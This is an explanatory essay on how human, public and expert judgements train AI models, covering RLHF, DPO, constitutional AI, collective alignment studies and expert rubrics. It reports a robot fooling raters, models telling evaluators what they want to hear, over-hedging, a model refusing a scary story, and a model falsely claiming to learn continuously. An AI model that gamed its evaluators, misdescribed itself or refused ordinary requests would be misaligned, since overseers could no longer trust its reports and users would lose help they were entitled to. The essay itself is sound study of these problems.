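# Collecting Human and Expert Judgements to Train AI, and Using AI to Help Raters Find Flaws

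## How people's judgements are used to train AI models

Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT in two broad stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this training relies on people's judgements. Developers pay raters to say which of the model's outputs are better, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

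A single rating task can be very small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives two answers a model might write to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other says that this sounds stressful and that panic is normal, then suggests one quick practice run and choosing the one or two points the audience should remember. Suppose a rater reads both and picks the second. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is one preference comparison. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these comparisons.

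Raters usually do a bit more than click on the better answer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, raters compared pairs of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Three to five people judged each pair, from a pool of more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions. Before training, developers often discard how much better the chosen answer was and keep only which one was chosen. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one.

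### From demonstrations to a trained model

The method began with robots and video games. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A programmer has to specify what earns the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to do that. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and say which they preferred, then used the answers to train a model of the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and got a less elegant flip. The team asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because people were far more consistent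 when comparing clips.

People usually first learn how this works for language models through InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Imitation teaches a model to answer prompts, but it gives the model only one answer to copy for each prompt and no examples of what to avoid.

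The comparisons came from contractors, who ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

The team then trained a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. To learn from comparisons it needs a rule connecting numbers to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

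$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Say the warm answer to the panicking speaker has a reward of 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the prediction is that a rater will pick the warm answer 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference matters (rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 73%). Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings likewise predicts who wins.

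Training uses the same formula to find rewards that fit the raters' choices. For each comparison, the computer calculates the probability of the rater's choice under the current rewards. The error to reduce is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the warm answer has a reward of 1.5 and the blunt answer 0.5, the error is 0.31 when a rater picks the warm answer and 1.31 when a rater picks the blunt one, so less probable choices change the rewards more. If 73 raters in 100 pick the warm answer, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is about 1.

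That 73% is ambiguous, though. Perhaps a quarter of people like bluntness, or perhaps everyone likes warmth and many were careless. The formula treats the two cases alike. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even when one option is plainly better. Under that assumption, the 73% becomes 71%, and the prediction can't exceed 95%, however large the difference in reward.

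Once the reward model exists, nobody has to judge every answer. The language model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The trouble is that the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those the raters saw. Developers therefore charge the language model for drifting away from its starting point, and maximise

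$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model in training writes that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the starting model writes it. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues set it at 0.02, so an answer that has become a thousand times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.14 points of reward. That penalty is fairly small, so a modest gain in reward outweighs a lot of drift.

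Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the optimisation also picks up the reward model's errors. In the 2017 experiments, when the team collected all its comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies never ended. InstructGPT tended to hedge too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters may have rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to score it highly.

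### Leaving out the reward model, or the rater

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. In the exact solution to the penalised objective above, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore compute the rewards it needs from the language model's own probabilities and train the model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer likelier relative to the rejected one, without trial and error. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this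 did as well as RLHF or better on summaries and short dialogues, and Lambert describes it as catching on widely from late 2023. The method saves a great deal of engineering but does not protect the model from bad comparisons. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, list it beside RLHF among the methods that depend on people judging outputs accurately.

A developer can also replace the human rater with a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, did this for judgements of harmfulness, guiding the model with a list of roughly ten written principles. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers. In one example, it had recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. When prompted to identify what was harmful in that answer, it wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and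 when prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. The team trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and the team used those choices to train a reward model in the usual way. People still compared answers for helpfulness. They also wrote the principles, in a manner the paper describes as "fairly ad hoc", so a few sentences now guided judgements that had previously depended on thousands of small human choices. AI raters have since become common, although Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models is unknown.

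RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. Developers increasingly use rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether the final answer is correct, especially for mathematics and programming. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists.

### Questions of value and questions of fact

Whether a panicking speaker should get the warm answer or the blunt one is a question of value. The right answer is the one people want, or would want after some thought, so there is no separate answer key for checking a rater's judgement.

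In the 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging the clips. Whether the hand is holding the object is a question of fact, so the raters would have been wrong even if ten thousand more had watched the same clips and agreed. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which gave the raters better evidence for judging depth.

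Raters can make mistakes about value too, in a sense. They may misread an answer, click the wrong button, or state a preference they would drop after a minute's reflection. The larger worry is that they may report their preferences accurately but be the wrong people to ask. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of these contractors, of the customers whose prompts they used, and of themselves, since they wrote the instructions. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source. If the group is wrong, the remedy is to ask other people and decide how much each group's answer should count, which is itself a question of value.

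Adding raters makes judgements of fact more accurate only if their mistakes are independent and so tend to cancel out. If 73% of raters prefer an answer because they believe a false statement in it, the reward model learns to score that answer about 1 point higher than the alternative, and optimisation pushes the language model towards the falsehood. More raters from the same population would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it half the time.

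Most rating tasks mix questions of fact with questions of value. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that being truthful and harmless usually mattered more than being helpful. The exception was an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the subject was not high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. Raters therefore had to judge whether an answer contained a false statement, which is a matter of fact, and how much falsehood a useful answer may contain, which is a matter of value. The same team had answered the value question differently when collecting its training data, telling raters to put helpfulness first. The reward model combines both judgements into a single number, and they cannot be recovered from it. A doctor comparing two medical answers also has to make both kinds of judgement, which is one reason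 to have experts write down their criteria as a rubric.

### Checking an answer and producing one

All of this relies on people recognising good outputs that they could not have made, or could not have made easily. For example, almost anyone can see whether a backflip has happened, even though few people could program one. Lambert calls it a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

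AI assistance for raters extends the same idea. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) identified a fundamental limitation of RLHF, which is that it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the model does. It proposed training models to help with evaluation, including critics that write comments on an output's flaws. A rater who would have missed a bug on line 400 of a program may be able to confirm it once a critic points to the line. OpenAI believed that even alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is "substantially easier" to evaluate than to produce, especially with assistance, but it gave no experiment to support this.

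The assumption that work is easier to check than to produce looks shaky in several places. Confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none, which is what a rater implicitly does by approving a program. OpenAI gives finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper as examples of work too hard for people to evaluate. Sometimes checking also takes most of the labour of producing. To judge a summary of a book they have not read, raters have to read the book or rely on another account of it. OpenAI had a model summarise the chapters, so the raters' verdicts can only be as reliable as those summaries.

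Optimisation makes the problem worse because, late in training, raters see outputs that the training process has selected for their approval. The robot hand example shows that looking right can be easier to learn than being right. Backflips were an easy test case because a clip that looks like a backflip almost always is one, but legal advice can look sound and still be wrong. OpenAI warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth.

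The assistant can also fail. OpenAI said that one limitation of its plan was that assistance could amplify even subtle biases and inconsistencies in the assistant. Pointing to a bug on line 400 is fairly safe, because the rater can check that line. If the rater cannot check a critique, they have to trust the assistant, and the judgement that goes into the training data is then the assistant's rather than the rater's.

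## Asking the public what values a model should follow

A user might tell a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and ask what she should do. People who agree on every medical fact will still disagree about the best answer. A developer who wants the answer to reflect the public's values has to choose whom to ask, what to show them, and how to turn thousands of replies into something that can train a model.

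Alignment researchers often skip these choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 commonly cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the model should follow. Only 29 papers reported the number of raters.

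Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Two members of the team read each paper, and the team reports about 85% agreement overall, but agreement on the fifteen questions in its reliability table averages about 70%. The readers agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat values as fixed means very little. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values at all, which is mediocre, but the majority on that question is 79%, so a fair number of readings could be wrong without overturning it.

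Using preferences as a stand-in for values loses information. Two people may both prefer the answer that tells the girl to see a doctor, one because she needs medical facts and the other because the doctor might talk her out of it. A preference comparison records the same choice for both, so a model trained on it can't learn what to do when the two reasons support different answers. Researchers have tried asking people to rank answers, vote on principles and explain their values in an interview, and these methods preserve very different amounts of people's reasoning.

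### Ranking answers

Ranking is the closest of these methods to ordinary RLHF. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers to questions on which reasonable people might differ. About a third lived in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could explain their rankings in writing in their own language. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave.

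Few people would read the whole Spec and comment on it, so OpenAI showed participants examples. It generated prompts related to a dozen principles in the Spec, such as expressing uncertainty, being empathetic and not responding with erotica or gore. Each prompt came with four candidate answers, one from GPT-4o and three representing different realistic opinions about how best to respond. Participants ranked the four and explained their choices. They also rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

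Suppose the girl's question had been one of the prompts. One answer might urge her to continue the pregnancy, another list her options neutrally, a third suggest talking to a pastor and a doctor, and a fourth stress that the decision is hers. A participant would rank the answers, explain the ranking in a sentence or two, and give a score for criteria such as respecting the girl's faith. If the participant wants none of the four answers, the ranking can't show it, but the explanation and the participant's own criteria can.

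OpenAI then had a reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers) read the Spec and rank the same four answers by how well they followed it. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on the limits of acceptable speech, specifically political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

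The 80% figure measures agreement between the ranker and the public, not public approval of the Spec. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data before it was given the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much. The Spec also leaves plenty open to interpretation, so a different ranker could produce a different figure.

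The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. It produced largely overlapping proposals whether it worked from large batches of conversations or one conversation at a time. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response once the number of participants grows, and the automated method's proposals depend on how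 its ranker interprets the Spec.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Some clarified unclear wording where participants agreed with what the Spec intended, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules high in the Spec's hierarchy. The reviewers also weighed risks that participants had not seen. For example, someone judging a single political message isn't thinking about a model writing millions of them, each tailored to a particular voter, and someone judging erotica in isolation isn't considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. These are good reasons for caution, but they apply to the topics on which participants and the Spec disagreed most. OpenAI also did not take its final proposals back to the participants,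 so it can't be sure that it interpreted their views correctly.

OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026): faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. The 2025 results are therefore probably still informative, though the 80% figure applies to the earlier version.

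The criteria may turn out to be more useful than the rankings, because they record what people want in an answer, which a ranking of four answers doesn't. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria from the same study, covering 986 prompts. Participants had scored each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and didn't want the answer to hint that poorer people are lazy.

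Combining the scores involves further value judgements. In the full dataset, a criterion's weight is its average score multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who scored it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that one person wrote and scored at 10 counts as much as one that 16 people scored at 5 on average. This weighting protects unusual opinions, since participants never saw each other's criteria, but it also gives one enthusiastic person a lot of influence. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

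"Compatible" is also debatable. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", under the short list the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It is hard to see how an answer could do both. One of OpenAI's models nonetheless received credit for both, although the script it suggested left a blank for the family's own belief.

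To test the criteria, the team had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the average ranking of everyone who saw a prompt on about 75% of pairs. They predict the group's preferences better than an individual's, as one would expect on questions chosen because people disagree about them.

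### Voting on principles

People can also decide on general rules and leave the individual answers to the model. Constitutional AI makes this fairly easy, because the model judges answers against a list of written principles, and the public can write that list. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this with 1,002 US adults in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that the team admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI. Pilots without that filter had attracted more spam.

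Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements irrelevant to training, 275 remained.

The team could have kept whatever most people supported, but a large group can then outvote a small one on everything. Polis instead sorts voters into groups that tend to vote alike (here there were two, one nearly twice the size of the other) and calculates what it calls group-aware consensus. For a statement $s$ this is

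$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

that is, the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. Say 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 72% of all participants then support it, a comfortable majority, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285. The lowest score to make it into the constitution was 0.723. Since neither probability can exceed 1, every principle needed the agreement of at least 72% of each group, and about 85% if the groups agreed equally.

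The researchers chose that threshold only to match the length of the constitution that Anthropic was already using, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final document has 75 principles. It shares roughly half of its concepts with Anthropic's constitution but puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

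Choosing statements by broad agreement doesn't help much with divisive questions. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both were excluded because the groups didn't reach consensus on them, which is sensible but leaves the model without guidance on a basic disagreement. Some of the statements that were kept are very hard to object to, such as preferring the response with "the most good qualities".

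For the girl's question, the public constitution favours an answer that respects human autonomy, reflects all sides, promotes good mental health and doesn't judge her. It also favours the answer least likely to harm "the user or anyone else". Nearly everyone can vote for that wording, but people who disagree about abortion will disagree about how a model should apply it, because they disagree about whether a fetus counts as "anyone else". The constitution also doesn't rank its principles, so when they conflict, the model doing the judging has to decide which matters more.

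To see whether the public constitution changed a model's behaviour, Huang and colleagues trained one model with it and an otherwise identical model with Anthropic's constitution. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and the difference was particularly large for disability. Raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly favoured the Anthropic model on harmlessness, but its lead of 22 Elo points means it would win only about 53% of comparisons, and the difference was barely statistically significant. On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often.

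The differences are clearer in individual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained that it wasn't, while the other model replied that it had no view. The public model also refused to write a very scary story. The researchers connect this refusal to the principle of choosing the "least scary" response, though whoever proposed that principle probably didn't have requests for scary stories in mind.

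The principle of showing "learning from mistakes and improvement" had a stranger result. When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it claimed to learn continuously and to become smarter with more data. The other model correctly replied that its knowledge was fixed after training. So a principle about good character seems to have taught the model to make a false claim about itself. Participants voted on the principle without seeing examples of the behaviour it might produce, which the researchers suggest providing in future.

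These examples are hand-picked, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing constitutions, noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. A principle that the public votes for may therefore have little or no effect in training.

### Interviewing people for their reasons

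Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that agreement with a statement is weak evidence of a person's values, because voters who agree with it may have quite different things in mind. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow for intimate conversation. The second criterion is a value because it reflects what the person cares about in life, while the first is merely instrumental.

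Each value goes on a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of what a person acting on the value would pay attention to. "Honesty" is too vague for a card. One person who values it may pay attention to the limits of the evidence and another to whether their words feel true to themselves, so these become separate cards.

Few people describe their values this way without help, so a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews participants. It first asks what a model should consider in responding to a particular user. If a participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a time they faced a similar choice and what they paid attention to then, or about someone they admire. It then drafts a card, which the participant can correct. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

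The second stage connects the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This may be because the first clarifies what mattered about the second, or balances the second against something else that matters. GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

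In one case, a parent wants to instil discipline in a child who won't do his homework. The parent realises that the point of discipline was a sense of achievement, and that sparking the child's curiosity is a better way to reach it. If a majority agrees that this is a gain in wisdom, a link runs from the discipline card to the curiosity card for that context. The cards and links form a "moral graph".

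The researchers used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values in the graph. PageRank gives more weight to links from pages that themselves have strong links. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then the support for A also counts toward D. An ordinary vote would count only the direct support for each value.

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who typically took 15 minutes. They could choose the girl's question, the one about homework, or one about the weapons carried by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value's final position was fair. For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, one of them on the girl's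 question. Participants rated the interviews higher than the votes on every question about legitimacy.

One published transcript shows how an interview can draw out the experience behind an opinion on abortion. A Christian participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant in college and had been scared, and that she later changed her mind about abortion as her faith matured. Ranking four answers would have captured little of this, and a vote would probably have dropped her opening statement because it split the groups.

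The chatbot turned her story into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that it should do this only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would apply only to its interactions with her and asked again whether she was satisfied. She said no. When it asked once more, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. The published card doesn't contain her condition, so the value in the graph is more tolerant than the one she held.

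The card then lost to one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which asks the model to consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as the process working, since it gets beneath ideology to something more people can endorse. A believer who thinks scripture binds people even against their conscience would call it a loss. The researchers also write that 89% of people whose values lost endorsed the winner ahead of their own. But the question they describe was whether a value's final position was fair, and people can think the result fair while still preferring their own value.

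The stories are another weak point because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that participants might be responding to GPT-4's persuasiveness. They could check this by showing half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of both changes, the links would mean very little.

They also hoped that the graph would give more weight to experience without anyone selecting experts in advance. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ordering as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one value, which came up in about 13 of 60 interviews (22%). The paper also didn't train a model on the graph, so it left open whether people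 would prefer the resulting chatbot.

### Framing, deliberation and legitimacy

All of these methods can lead people towards the researchers' own ideas. At least nine of the 21 statements that Huang and colleagues started with reappear almost word for word among the 75 public principles, including those against torture, slavery and cruelty and against threatening humanity. Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the starting statements had made a material difference, given that 275 statements were eventually in play, and the nine may simply have been popular. But seven of the 21 came from Anthropic's constitution, so some of the overlap between that constitution and the public principles reflects what Anthropic put in. OpenAI's ready-made criteria carry the same risk, and Hitzig and colleagues say that the criteria may have anchored responses. Researchers could measure the effect fairly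 cheaply by giving a random half of participants different starting material.

A related complaint is that people answer alone, in minutes, and may give opinions they would drop after a conversation. The stories in the moral graph are partly meant to fix this, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But participants who object to a story can't get a reply. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes an experiment that came closer to real deliberation, a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of people in the UK. In groups of four or five, participants gave their opinions on a public question, and an AI system called the Habermas Machine drafted four statements meant to capture their common ground. The experiment still left out the fact-finding and expert testimony of a normal citizens' assembly, and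 each round lasted only about 15 minutes.

AI systems could also deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a public platform where AI agents do this, each starting from one person's views. This gets around the shortage of time, but much of the case for deliberation is that people come to understand each other and sometimes change their minds, and an agent can't do that for them. The approach also assumes that an agent can predict what its person would say. This is part of the larger question of whether AI can predict people's values without asking them, which also matters for work such as *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026).

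Even when the process is careful, imposing its results on people who disagree with them needs to be justified. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the public constitution as a step towards more democratic alignment but points out that it involves a kind of majority rule. That description isn't quite fair, because group-aware consensus is much stricter than a simple majority. The objection still holds for anyone in the minority on a given principle, and for the many people outside the United States who would use a model whose principles Americans had chosen.

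Personalisation helps with some disagreements about values. If some users want warmth and others want bluntness, a model can give each group what it prefers, and researchers can try to model individual raters' values instead of averaging them. Personalisation doesn't help where one user's preference affects other people, as with tailored political persuasion. Those cases need a common rule, which the developer currently sets. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from 2026, describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In the 2025 study, however, the public had no vote on the final changes, and OpenAI could decline any proposal. The process was closer to a consultation than an election, but it can still be worth running if the developer publishes what it refused and why.

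Developers also decide what to ask about. OpenAI chose which parts of the Spec were subjective enough to need public input, and it generated the prompts. Participants could write a new criterion for a prompt but could not suggest that the study was asking about the wrong things. The moral graph's three scenarios also came from the researchers. Polis gives the public more control because participants write most of the statements. However, the moderators removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution would not have enabled the model to do so. Studies could just as easily let participants propose prompts for others to rank, which would at least show developers which disagreements the public thinks are important.

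## Hiring experts and writing down what they count as good

AI developers now pay doctors, lawyers, bankers and many other professionals to judge what models write and, increasingly, to write down what a good answer would contain. For example, when a parent tells a chatbot "My baby has a fever", a good reply depends largely on medical facts, such as how young a baby has to be for a fever to be an emergency. Doctors are the people to ask, since asking more members of the public would not settle such questions.

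Josh Dzieza of The Verge interviewed more than 30 of these workers. The Chinese version of the report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), attributes the move towards professionals to a fear that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on ordinary ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be much use. Programming was the exception because a computer can test code, but no such test exists for a financial analysis. AI companies therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who would write criteria to use in place of such a test.

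General raters also can't see some errors. To most people, a reply with the wrong paracetamol dose for a baby looks the same as one with the right dose.

### Setting up a scheme

A developer first has to decide whose expertise it needs, and be more specific than "doctors". For the fever question, it might want paediatricians and someone who regularly talks to frightened parents on the phone. Different parts of the work also suit different people. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used 14 clinicians from seven hospitals in China. Two set the scope and the rules, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence behind them, and two settled disputes. The clinicians declared any ties to the models under test or to organisations that write medical guidelines, and anyone with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion took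 no part in the final decision on it.

Developers often recruit through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which find the experts and sell the data. Mercor's applicants turn on their cameras and talk to an AI interviewer. One applicant, whom Dzieza's report in 凤凰网 calls Katya, thought the interviewer had actually read her CV because it asked about details in it. Her job offer came with a contract, a background check and software to monitor her computer.

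An interview and a background check can help establish that someone is a lawyer, but plenty of good lawyers would write bad criteria, so it is better to test the criteria themselves. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for clinical notes in 823 cases. A clinician picked the best and worst notes for each case, and a model scored both notes three times with each rubric. A rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 1,646 (28%) passed. Some of the failures may have been due to scoring errors by the model, and a rubric that passes might still be useless for ranking two decent notes. Even so, a developer that skips this kind of check is probably training on many rubrics that don't work.

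Specific instructions help raters judge consistently. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites research showing that raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on their overall impression, and that they often need worked examples. For the fever question, "Gives appropriate safety advice" is a poor criterion because two doctors could apply it differently and a non-doctor could hardly apply it. A better criterion is "tells the parent to seek urgent care if the baby is under three months old", which anyone can check.

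Pay depends heavily on the profession. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, as its chief executive discusses in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor promised copywriting work from $45 an hour. General data workers earn far less. The Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed 160 of them in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and they reported a median of $15 an hour.

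The developer also has to choose what the experts will produce. A paediatrician who reads two replies to the fever question can pick the better one in a few minutes, but the choice doesn't record why. Correcting a reply takes longer but shows exactly what was wrong with it. An ideal answer written by an expert (the industry calls it a "golden output") gives the model something to imitate, although several different replies may be equally good. A rubric is slow to write, but the developer can use it to score any reply to that question, including thousands the model hasn't written yet, which reinforcement learning requires.

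Some projects collect several kinds of data at once. On Katya's first project, a few hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Other clients want rubrics only for tasks that models fail, so the worker first has to find a question that the model answers badly.

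A cheaper option is to let a model write the first draft. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, a model drafted a rubric from the case and the original doctor's reply. Physicians then listed missing criteria and wrong weights in repeated rounds until they had no more changes to request. This saves time, but a doctor editing a draft may not notice what it leaves out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made AI judges about 27% more accurate in one benchmark. The gain may be different when experts only edit the model's criteria. The survey also warns against having the same model write the rubric and do the scoring, because that inflates the scores.

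### HealthBench and its grader

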